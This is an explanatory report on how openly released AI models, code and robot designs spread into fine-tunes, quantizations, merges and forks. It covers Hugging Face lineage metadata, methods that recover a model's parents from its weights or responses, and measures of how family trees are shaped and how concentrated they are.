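# How fast openly released models, code and robot designs spread into derivatives and clones

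## What does it mean for a released artifact to spread?

Many AI and robotics developers publish part of what they make. A company may post the weights of a language model, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A university group may post the code behind a paper, and a robotics team may post the drawings and parts list for a mechanical arm. Each of these is an artifact, meaning anything released that other people can reuse. People download artifacts, alter them, put them into products and often publish their own versions. This process is called diffusion. Forecasters study it to estimate who will have a capability and when, and it matters to developers deciding whether to publish something all at once, in stages or not at all.

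A derivative is a modified version of an earlier artifact. A clone is a copy that someone other than the author makes with little or no change. A replication is an equivalent artifact that a separate group builds without using the original, often from a published description.

What others can do with a model depends on what its developer publishes. USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, separates fully open models, whose weights, training data and training code are public, from open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose data is private. People can run, modify and republish a model with only its weights, but they can't rebuild it from scratch. Users of a closed model can only send it text and get text back. Most famous "open" models are open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which came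 with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

Much of the public record for models is on the Hugging Face Hub, the best-known model hub, which is a service where people upload, describe and download models. The chipmaker Nvidia moved to buy the Hub's owner for $12.9 billion in August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder managed by the version-control software Git, which logs every change. On 28 October 2026, the Hub's public index, Hugging Face's *Models*, listed 3,192,960 entries. Alibaba's Qwen family of models had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

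### One model, from upload to product

EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 14 August 2026, and that by 16 September it had more "likes" from users than any other model on the Hub. The upload leaves a dated history of files: the weights, a configuration file and a model card, which is a text page describing the model. A derivative's page can be older than its parent, though. The user huginnfork opened repositories for compressed copies (*qwen38 27b*) before Alibaba had released the model, with a note that the weights would follow.

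The Hub measures downloads by counting requests for a marker file in the repository, by default the small configuration file, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains. The total is therefore not a count of people or of complete transfers. A request for the file's header alone also counts, so a program that only checks whether its stored copy is current can add to the total. The count can also miss downloads. According to a reply in the company's forum under *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a program that fetches only the weights adds nothing. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, is about all-time totals that went down.

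Some people who download a model train it further on their own data. The result is called a fine-tune, and the model they started from is its base model. CyberNative-AI (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model in the same series, and published the training settings and a link to the base model.

Full retraining of 27 billion weights is expensive, so many people instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the trainer leaves W unchanged and learns two thin tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k). The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 5,000 and r is 64, W holds 25 million numbers, while B and A together hold 640,000, or about 2.6 per cent as many. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) advise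 beginners to publish only the adapter, with the exact name and revision of its base model, because an adapter is useless without the model it was trained on.

Other people make smaller copies called quantizations, which store the model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, for example, uses 8 bits per weight where the original uses 16. FriendliAI, a company that publishes its own quantizations, gives sizes of 30.35 gigabytes at 8 bits and 18.31 at 4 bits, compared with roughly 55 for the original. Rounding the weights also introduces error. FriendliAI reports that the rounded weights differ from the originals by an average of 2.6 per cent at 8 bits and 11.8 per cent at 4, though these figures don't measure error in the model's answers.

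A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, which works only if the models have the same structure. The example in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* has two parents, a role-play model called InfinityRP and a version of a model called Layla. (Practitioners also say "merged" when they fold an adapter permanently into its base. That model has only one parent and counts as a fine-tune.)

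Fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges can all be recorded in the same model card field, base_model. The uploader or the uploading software fills it in, and the Hub infers which of the four relations applies unless the uploader states it. These entries make up a model's lineage, the record of what came from what. A model's family tree consists of all its recorded descendants and the links between them. The field is optional, and some uploaders leave it blank. For example, *Qwen3.5-27B_Homebrew-v2* from Nitral's Archive has no model card and no declared parent, although its name suggests one. Two quantizations descend from it.

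Use in a product is the hardest step to see. Outsiders know that Thinking Machines built the model options of its Tinker service entirely on open weights because the company is open about it, an example from Hugging Face's spring review (2026). A firm that copies Qwen3.8-27B to its own servers and sells a chatbot under its own brand may leave no public trace except one download.

### Code and robot designs

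GitHub, a hosting service also built on Git, is the equivalent of the Hub for source code. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, which the new owner can change independently of the original. GitHub records the fork's parent and the date it was made. Many forks never change, and others exist only so that someone can propose a correction to the original, so a fork is not always a derivative. Programmers also copy repositories directly to their own computers. Git's command for this is "clone", a narrower meaning than the one above. GitHub shows the number of these copies only to people who can edit the repository, and only for the past two weeks. When someone pastes a few functions into another project, the matching text is the only trace, because GitHub records no link.

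A robot design consists of drawings, circuit layouts, a parts list, assembly instructions and control software. Many designers attach an open hardware licence, which lets anyone make, modify and sell the machine. The CERN Open Hardware Licence has permissive and reciprocal versions. The reciprocal versions require people who distribute a modified design, or products made from it, to share their changed files, which in principle produces a public record of derivatives.

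Unlike a model or a program, a robot design still has to be built after its files are copied. Someone has to buy motors, print parts and assemble them, and no server records that. Builders may leave other evidence, such as a posted photograph or an order for a kit. Some record their robot's movements with LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, and upload a dataset that normally names the type of robot.

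### Copies, derivatives, use and capability

People who say that a release has "spread" may mean any of four things, and an artifact can score high on one and close to zero on another.

| | Open-weight model | Code repository | Robot design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies taken | Requests for a marker file | Forks; copies to private computers, mostly invisible | File downloads, where the host counts them |
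| Derivatives published | Repositories that name the model as their base | Forks with changes of their own | Modified design files |
| Machines or systems in use | No central record | Installations; other projects that list the code as a requirement | Kit sales, photographs, uploaded robot data |
| Actors able to do something new | No counter | No counter | No counter |

Copies taken are the easiest measure of spread to count, but also the easiest to misread. Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate the download figures of small models. A model's own page can also miss most of the recorded downloads, because derivatives are counted on separate pages. In late October 2026, Hugging Face showed 117,000 downloads for a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large Chinese model, and 1.38 million for a quantization of it by the research group ISTA-DASLab. The exact ratio means little, because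 the quantization is in a format where each file counts as a separate download.

Published derivatives are a better sign that people are working with an artifact, but the total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. A published derivative may also be little used. The fine-tune by CyberNative-AI, for example, showed 23 downloads in a month.

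How much a model is used has no fixed relation to its number of downloads or published derivatives. A company can run ten thousand copies of a model from a single download, and a hobbyist can publish a dozen quantizations in an afternoon and never run any of them again.

The measure of spread that usually matters for policy is the number of people, firms and states that can now do something they could not do before. No website records this number, which depends on what each actor already had. Someone who could use the same model through a paid service gains control over it and the freedom to modify it, but perhaps few new abilities. A quantization adds nothing to what the model can do, but it may let thousands of people run the model on computers that could not hold the original.

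### How artifacts reach new actors

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, research from 2022 for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier looks at spread actor by actor. The research covers GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI kept private, and eight similar models. Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an artifact, which can happen by several routes.

In open publication, the makers, or someone with their permission, put the artifact where the public can get it, as happened with Qwen3.8-27B. Replication, in Cottier's strict sense, means training a model from random starting weights, with an architecture identical to the original's, until it performs within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. Cottier concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Matching the original with a different architecture would not count as replication in this sense, though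 the outcome is much the same to a forecaster, so the broader definition given earlier is more useful here. Incremental research covers the common case where a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.

Cottier's introduction to the series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, also lists leaks and theft among the routes, but the case studies leave them out because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. Leaks began to matter soon afterward, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network in March 2023.

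Cottier also considers multiple discovery, where two groups arrive at the same idea independently. It is not really a route, because nothing passes between the groups, but it affects how much a developer can achieve through secrecy. If a rival would have found the same thing a month later anyway, secrecy delays the rival by only that month.

Spread by one route can also make spread by another easier. Datasets, training software, smaller models and descriptions of methods all help others rebuild a model whose weights remain private. Rethink Priorities calls this process a diffusion cascade. Hub and GitHub records cover open publication fairly well, but they include replication and incremental research only when the new group publishes its own result. They are also likely to miss theft, since thieves have good reason to leave no record.

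### Speed, reach and lifetime

Staged release means publishing an artifact in steps, by size, by part or by group of users. The developer hopes to learn from each step, or to give other people time to prepare, before taking the next. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019.

The value of the delay depends on the pace of events in between, and the total number of downloads or derivatives is a poor measure of pace. A diffusion curve is more informative because it plots the cumulative number of adoptions or derivatives, N(t), against the time t since release. Speed is how fast the curve climbs, measured for instance by the time it takes to get to half its final height. Reach is the final height, and lifetime is how long new adoptions keep arriving. Suppose one model gains 1,000 derivatives in its first month and none afterwards, while another gains 100 a month for ten months.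 Comparing totals after thirty days would make the first model look ten times as important, while comparing them after a year would show no difference, because both have the same reach. Yet a government with four weeks to respond to a dangerous release would have faced about 1,000 derivatives in the first case and about 100 in the second.

When the first developer keeps a capability private, timing has to start earlier, when the developer shows what its system can do. The capability lag is the time from then until others have the same capability, for example in an open model. Lifetime describes interest in a model rather than its availability, since existing copies will still run even if people stop downloading the model and building on it.

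## How do researchers establish what was made from what?

To draw a diffusion curve for a model's derivatives, researchers need a list of the derivatives and a date for each one. On the Hugging Face Hub, both come mainly from metadata, the structured information that accompanies each model. The metadata has many gaps, and if the gaps grow or shrink over time, they change how fast a model seems to spread.

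### What uploaders declare

Researchers identify a model's parent mainly from the base_model field, which uploaders or their software fill in and the Hub turns into a tag. Anyone can collect these tags in bulk. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did so for 1.86 million models and then fetched the model cards one by one. About 67 per cent of the models had a card. About 30 per cent of derivatives had a card with wording such as "automatically generated", and this wording appeared only on fine-tunes and adapters. Laufer and colleagues think training software writes it. If so, whether a model has a declared parent may depend partly on which program its maker used.

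Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that model hubs have no way to verify the entries on model cards. Many cards are also vague. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used a language model to read the cards in a collection of about 800,000 models. Roughly 60 per cent of the models had no card or a card with no useful information about their origin. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models named their direct parent. Many named only the original model at the top of the family.

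Estimates of the share of models with a declared parent differ somewhat. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on the Hub, gives 37.6 per cent for an undated snapshot of about 889,000 models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share below 30 per cent when the Hub had more than 1.5 million models. Both percentages are of all models, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. The share among derivatives must therefore be higher, but nobody can calculate it from the metadata.

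Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these collections for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They downloaded metadata for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. For each model they looked first for a base_model tag. If they found none, they searched the adapter's configuration, where training software often records the base model, and then two fields taken from the model card. Searching in a fixed order gave them one answer when the fields disagreed. They found a parent for 750,495 models, or 29 per cent. They then removed empty entries, models listed as their own parents and links of unclear type, which left 682,785 links.

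This search finds only links that someone recorded. Wei and colleagues point out that Qwen3 clearly continues the work on Qwen2, but the metadata may not link them. The type of link shown in their network can also be misleading. The network labels Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B a merge because its listed parents include a vision model and a language model. These have different structures, so nobody could have averaged their weights.

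Hugging Face's creation dates are wrong for models uploaded before 2 March 2022, when the site began recording them. It gave every older model that same date, as Laufer and colleagues confirmed in their data. Several years of derivatives of BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, therefore appear to arrive in one day. Analysts can include these derivatives in a total but have to leave them out when they measure how fast models spread.

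### Recovering parents from weights

If an uploader doesn't say which model theirs was built from, the weights may still show it. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Models trained separately from random starting weights end up with very different weights, even when they have the same architecture. Horwitz and colleagues used this difference in MoTHer, a method that reconstructs models' family trees from their weights.

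MoTHer first measures the distance between every pair of models. For ordinary fine-tunes, it averages the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between matching layers. For models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, it uses a sharper measure, the rank of the difference between their weights. A LoRA adapter of rank r adds a table BA with at most r independent rows, so a parent and child differ by a table of rank r or less. Two children with adapters of ranks r₁ and r₂ can differ by a table of rank up to r₁ + r₂. MoTHer then groups nearby models into families and looks for parents within each family.

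Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. MoTHer gets the direction from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For the weights w in a layer with mean μ, where E means the average,

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

In the researchers' experiments, this score, summed over the layers, rose almost steadily during broad initial training and fell almost steadily during specialised fine-tuning. So if one of two closely related fine-tunes came from the other, the one with the higher score is probably the parent. The program adds a penalty to links whose direction conflicts with the scores, then finds the tree with the lowest total of distances and penalties.

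Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on more than 500 models, most of which they had trained for the purpose. The main test used four groups of 105 image-recognition models, with five families in each group. A link counted as correct only if both its position and its direction were right. MoTHer correctly identified all links for adapters of varying rank, 96 per cent for adapters of equal rank and 94 per cent for full fine-tunes. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent in the group that mixed adapters with full fine-tunes, which is closest to a real hub. The researchers also tested MoTHer on five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 when the two were siblings.

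In these tests, the user had to tell the program how many families there were and whether each model came from broad training or specialised fine-tuning. MoTHer also assumes that each model has only one parent, which excludes models made by merging others.

The earlier method did much worse on larger real families. Horwitz and colleagues compared it with a new method on three families from Hugging Face for the Model Atlas, their planned map of public models. They also tried a baseline that assigned every model to the parent with the most children.

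| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method | Most common parent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% | 25% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% | 37% |

The atlas method also compares weights, but it uses upload dates to decide which model is the parent. In more than 400,000 declared relationships, the parent was older than the child 99.73 per cent of the time. It assumes that exact copies and quantizations have no children, because their weights are so close to the originals' that it could easily mistake one for the parent of a later fine-tune. That assumption held for 99.41 per cent of declared quantizations. Without the assumption about quantizations, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80 to 37 per cent.

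Another rule separates chains from fans, which can look alike. A developer creates a chain by uploading several saved stages of one training run, and a fan by uploading several fine-tunes of the same parent with slightly different settings. In a fan, siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent. The program checks whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates. If they do, it treats them as a chain and links each model to the closest earlier one. Otherwise, it links the model to the oldest of its close neighbours.

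The 79 to 85 per cent accuracy comes from an easier task than mapping the whole Hub. The researchers took the correct answers from declared links, so the test left out the undocumented models the method is meant to place. They also limited the number of childless derivatives under each parent to keep the download manageable, and gave the program the parents of merges where uploaders had named them. The results may be a fair guide to ordinary fine-tunes whose makers forgot the tag, but they are weak evidence about models whose makers hid the origin.

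*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers deliberate deception. A thief may disguise a stolen model by removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it repeatedly, and someone else may falsely claim that a well-known model came from theirs. MoTHer can work despite some disguise. On one set of its authors' own models, it still got 68 per cent of links right after they had removed 99 per cent of the weights, but that test didn't involve an opponent who knew how the method worked. For individual disputes, Shang and colleagues propose a check in which the claimed owner supplies evidence such as test data and the parent's initial weights. This can settle who owns a model, but it would be hard to run on millions of uploads.

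### Recovering parents from a model's responses

When a company offers a derivative only as a paid service, outsiders can't compare its weights with those of other models, but they can compare its responses. Ogawa and colleagues describe two earlier methods of this kind. Model Provenance Testing compares next-word predictions to test whether two models are related, and PhyloLM uses generated text to arrange models by similarity. Neither method shows which model came from which, because similarity is the same in both directions.

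The TRACE method recovers the direction of descent, but it needs the model's word probabilities, not just its generated text. The tester supplies a question with a fixed answer and records the probability the model assigns to each word of the answer. Some paid services return these probabilities. Fine-tuning on a task raises these probabilities for the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep part of the increase.

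For a possible parent f and a model m, let δ be the average log-probability under m minus the average under f, calculated separately for each task. The main version, TRACE-Edge, scores the pair as

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences and δ_min is the lowest. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only. An earlier ancestor should differ on several, and a descendant should show differences below zero.

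Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths, which raises its maths score by 0.6, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, which raises its translation score by 0.4. The final model differs from the maths model only on translation, so the maths model gets a parent score of 0.4. The base model differs on both tasks and gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so TRACE-Edge correctly chooses the maths model. But if the maths gain were 1.0, the base model would get 0.6, and TRACE-Edge would choose the grandparent instead of the parent. In the experiments, maths training did have a far larger effect than training on the other tasks.

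Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees, each with seven or nine models, from three base models and seven tasks. In the main test, the researchers gave their program, TRACE-Edge, the root of each tree and a list of every task that might have been used to train its models. TRACE-Edge found the right parent for 74 per cent of models when it had the original training examples, and for 56 per cent when it had fresh examples of the same tasks. A simpler method based on similar predictions, also given the root, got 62 and 51 per cent. Calling every model a direct child of the root would have been right 32 per cent of the time.

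Outsiders seldom have the training data, so the results with fresh examples matter more to them. Those results varied widely. On trees that began with Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge identified only 23 per cent of parents, while calling every model a child of the root would have identified 33 per cent. When the program also had to guess the root, its average over all the trees fell from 56 to about 48 per cent. A comparison of weights found every link in the main trees but didn't show which model was the parent. Comparing responses can help an auditor check a particular supplier, but it is too unreliable for counting derivatives across a hub.

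### How the counting rule changes the total

Even with a complete record of lineage, analysts would reach different totals because they disagree about what counts as a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. Such a tag may show that a model is connected to Qwen without identifying which model it was made from.

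In August, Hugging Face reported 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) puts Alibaba's own total that month at more than 300,000. The Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT describes the lower figure as covering Hugging Face alone, so Alibaba may have included other hubs. Counting every model tagged "Qwen" could also explain most of the gap. Hugging Face's narrower total grew by about 34 per cent between the March and August reports. If the count of tagged models grew at the same rate, it would have reached roughly 268,000 by August without any other hub. Rai's article doesn't explain how Alibaba reached its total, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

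Comparisons between developers also depend on the counting rule. The August report counted 2.6 times as many derivatives for Qwen as for all Meta's models, but 4.7 times as many as for Meta's Llama family alone. It also ranked Unsloth, which publishes quantizations and copies prepared for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Many of Unsloth's uploads are versions of Qwen. If someone fine-tunes one of these versions, the new model is included only in Unsloth's total when researchers count direct children, but also in Qwen's when they count all descendants.

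Growth rates calculated from published totals can be wrong for the same reasons. The increase from 113,000 to 151,448 works out at about 256 new derivatives a day between the two publication dates, but the August report gives a rate of 180 to 210 a day for the first seven months of the year. The March report may have used older data, or Hugging Face may have changed its counting rule. Applying one rule to dated records gives a more reliable growth rate than subtracting one published total from another.

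### Correcting for undeclared parents

A consistent rule still gives the wrong growth rate if uploaders become better at declaring parents. If D is the true number of new public derivatives in a month and p is the share that declare a parent, the number tagged is p × D. Suppose D rises from 100 to 200 a month while p rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The number tagged then rises from 60 to 160, a 2.67-fold increase, although the true number only doubled. If p had stayed at 60 per cent, the totals would have been too low but the growth rate would have been right.

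An analyst can correct for undeclared derivatives by dividing each month's declared count by p, the share of that month's derivatives that declare a parent: 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200. To estimate p, the analyst can draw a random sample of the month's models that declare no parent and look for signs of one in their names, cards, configuration files and weights. Suppose the first month has 60 declared derivatives and 140 models that declare no parent. The analyst checks 35 of the 140 and finds that 10 are derivatives. That suggests about 40 of the 140 are undeclared derivatives, so p = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.6.

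Because the sample is so small, the usual 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 23 to 63 undeclared derivatives. That puts the month's true total between 83 and 123. Mistakes in identifying parents add to the uncertainty. Sampling also has to cover each period of the curve, because a change in popular training software could raise p suddenly. The share of all models with a declared parent was just under 30 per cent in both the atlas study and Wei and colleagues' data, but this doesn't show that p was stable, because the proportion of models trained from scratch could have changed at the same time.

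Deletions also distort measured growth. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models they identified, about 5 per cent, were no longer on the Hub. One was the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its deletion left 3,038 broken links, and the researchers restored the model to their map by hand. Deleted derivatives are harder to notice because they usually have no derivatives of their own that link back to them. Older uploads have had more time to be deleted. If uploaders published 100 derivatives in each of two months but later deleted 20 from the first and 5 from the second, the surviving record would show 19 per cent growth where there was none. Analysts can avoid this by saving copies of the metadata at regular intervals and counting each model when it first appears.

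Spam, by contrast, inflates the totals. One account can upload hundreds of trivial variants and name Qwen as the parent of each. Researchers can compare weights to remove exact copies, and limit how many models count per account to reduce the effect of mass uploads. A minimum number of downloads is a cruder filter, partly because bots can inflate downloads. About half the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total, according to Hugging Face, so a threshold at that level would also discard many genuine derivatives.

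Counts from Hugging Face leave out models on other hubs, which have to be counted separately. For Qwen, the obvious omission is ModelScope, Alibaba's own hub. Adding the two totals would double-count any model uploaded to both hubs, so analysts first have to match the files.

None of these corrections account for private derivatives, which leave no tags or weights on a public hub. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and laboratories hold many more models than the public hubs do, but they give no estimate. Public counts therefore understate the total. They still show the growth rate correctly if the private share stays constant, but if companies publish a smaller share of their derivatives over time, public counts can level off while the total keeps rising.

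## What do the family trees of open models look like?

Laufer and colleagues surveyed 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face Hub in 2025. In their data, the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 models across five generations, including the base model. The base model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Sixteen of the 18 had no children of their own. The other two, both fine-tunes, had 128 descendants between them, most from just one.

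Nearly nine in ten Granite derivatives descend from the base model through one of two fine-tunes. Any changes the developers of those two models made, such as to how readily the model refuses a request, may have passed to many later models. If everyone had started from IBM's original, each developer's changes would have stayed in their own model.

### How Laufer and colleagues built the trees

Laufer and colleagues relied on declared parents, so their trees leave out derivatives with no declared parent. Each tree is also narrower than what people usually call a model family. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of one Alibaba release, but neither is the other's declared parent, so each starts its own tree. The 170,000 derivatives that Hugging Face credits to Qwen belong to many trees.

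The researchers used only fine-tune links when they compared related models. They left out merges because a model with two parents doesn't fit into a tree, and adapters and quantizations because these seldom have children. When they measured the shapes of whole families, they kept merges but counted only the first parent listed for each.

In their data, about 79 per cent of fine-tunes are first-generation, 16 per cent are second-generation and 6 per cent are deeper. These shares come from counts of 191,072 fine-tune links, 40,922 sequences of two links and 10,965 sequences of three. Each fine-tune has one parent in these trees, so every sequence of a given length ends at a different model. The real trees are probably somewhat deeper, because many uploaders name the original model instead of the derivative they used. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*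 (2025) reports a similar pattern in a smaller collection, where most trees had at most two generations of derivatives.

Some of the depth in these trees comes from how developers package their own releases, not from outsiders building on each other's work. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B together with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its own fine-tune trained to follow instructions. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, a quantization of the Instruct model by the user bartowski is a grandchild of Qwen2.5-7B, even though bartowski only compressed a model that Alibaba had finished.

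### Broadcast or viral spread

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways something can become popular. In a broadcast, many people take it directly from one source. In viral spread, each person passes it to a few others, over many generations. We can tell the two apart from the links in a tree but not from its growth curve, because both can produce the S shape that Laufer and colleagues saw in the ten largest trees.

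Goel and colleagues define the structural virality of a tree T as the mean distance between all pairs of its members:

ν(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of members and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between members i and j, ignoring the direction of the links.

If all 146 of Granite's derivatives had come straight from the base model, the tree would be a star. The base model would be one link from each derivative, which accounts for 146 pairs, and the other 10,585 pairs would be siblings, two links apart. The mean distance would be (146 × 1 + 10,585 × 2) ÷ 10,731, or about 1.99, and it would stay below 2 however large the star grew. If each model had instead come from the one before it, the tree would be a chain with a mean distance of (n + 1)/3, where n is the number of models. For these 147 models, that is about 49.3.

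| Possible shape of a tree with 147 models | Generations below the base model | Structural virality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Star: all derivatives come from the base model | 1 | 1.99 |
| 18 come from the base model, the other 128 from one of those 18 | 2 | 2.19 |
| Each model has two children until the total is reached | 7 | 8.77 |
| Chain: each model comes from the one before | 146 | 49.33 |

The real Granite tree must score higher than the second shape, because two of its children had descendants and these form several generations.

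Laufer and colleagues found low structural virality in many of the Hub's trees, meaning they are mostly broadcasts, but some models sat nearly 40 generations below the top of their tree. A single long chain can make a tree very deep without changing its general shape. For example, suppose a tree has 10,000 models, of which 9,959 are direct children of the base model with no children of their own, and another 40 form one chain. The tree is 40 generations deep, but its structural virality is only about 2.16. The researchers don't explain the deepest chains. A single developer could create one by repeatedly retraining a model, uploading each round and naming the previous round as its parent.

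Goel and colleagues found much the same on Twitter, where they traced about a billion posts linking to news, videos, pictures and petitions. Structural virality was typically low however many people shared an item, and popular items got most of their reach from their largest single broadcast. Broadcasts should be common on the Hub because anyone can download the original, so a developer has little reason to start from someone else's derivative unless it offers something extra.

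Structural virality ignores which model came first, which is a weakness when studying lineages. Suppose Granite's base model had only one child, and that child had the other 145 models as its children. The tree would still be a star and score 1.99, but nearly everyone would be building on the derivative. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the starting point. It calculates the average distance from each member with descendants to those descendants, then adds up the averages. On this measure, the original star scores 1 and the star centred on the derivative scores about 2.99.

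### A few models with most of the children

A small share of base models accounts for most fine-tunes. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models (1.26 per cent) accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tunes. They excluded early models such as GPT-2 and the BERT variants, whose upload dates are wrong. Monitoring those 52 models would capture most fine-tuning, but capturing the rest would require monitoring the other 4,069. The 52 are also much easier to identify in hindsight than on the day they are released.

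Wei and colleagues found the same inequality in their larger network from February 2026. Among models with at least five direct derivatives, the number of models with k derivatives roughly followed a power law, proportional to k^(−1.92). At that exponent, models with at least 100 direct derivatives are only about eight times as common as models with at least 1,000. The few largest parents therefore account for a large share of all direct derivatives, and the average number per model is a poor guide to a typical model.

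Merges also connect separate family trees in their network. The largest connected group contains 299,490 models, or 43.7 per cent of the total, joined by 324,020 links. A tree of that size would need only 299,489 links; the more than 24,000 extra links come from models with several declared parents. The other 29,361 groups have an average of 13 models each. Laufer and colleagues had suggested that merging might eventually connect nearly every model on the Hub. Some of the connections are looser than others, however, because the network also labels systems assembled from different kinds of parts, such as Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, as merges.

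Downloads are even more concentrated than fine-tunes. In Bhandari and colleagues' data, 249 of 714,018 models received 80 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the top 200 models received 49.6 per cent. These figures can't describe the same set of downloads, because if the top 200 models received 49.6 per cent, the top 249 could have received at most about 62 per cent. The two sources may have covered different periods or counted downloads differently.

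*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports figures that Hugging Face published in August. Only 1.5 per cent of model repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face had reported that about half of models had fewer than 200. The growth of the Hub doesn't explain the increase. The Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of the year, and even if all 530,000 new models had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen from half to only 59 per cent. Hugging Face probably changed what it was counting, so the two reports are poor evidence that downloads became more concentrated.

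The most downloaded models can differ from the ones people build on most. In Laufer and colleagues' data, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children. The most downloaded model was Falconsai's detector of explicit pictures, which websites may run automatically on the images people upload. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports that programs fetched all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, 1.55 billion times in seven months, although only 5,156 users had "liked" it. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Thirteen of the 25 were dated 2022, though models with that date on the Hub can be older.

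Models two or more derivations removed from the original receive few downloads. Longpre and colleagues put their share at 7 per cent in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

Many people can make derivatives of the same few parent models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them.

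### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues borrowed ideas from genetics to study what models inherit. In place of DNA, they used each model's metadata on the Hub, such as its tags for licence, language, task and software library. They listed the terms in each model's metadata, giving more weight to terms that few models use. They then calculated the cosine similarity between two models' lists, which is 1 when the mix of terms is the same and 0 when the models share no terms.

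The researchers found that the metadata of sibling models, those fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent's. If each fine-tune had copied its parent's metadata with a few random changes, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes would separate them instead of one. Fine-tunes must therefore tend to change in the same ways. The researchers saw the same pattern when they compared model cards and when they used two other measures of similarity.

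Shared software could explain much of this. Two people who fine-tune Granite with the same program may get the same automatic tags, which IBM's own model lacks. Large families also dominate the result, because the researchers sampled from all pairs of siblings, and a parent with 500 fine-tunes supplies 124,750 pairs. Similar metadata is also weak evidence that two models behave alike.

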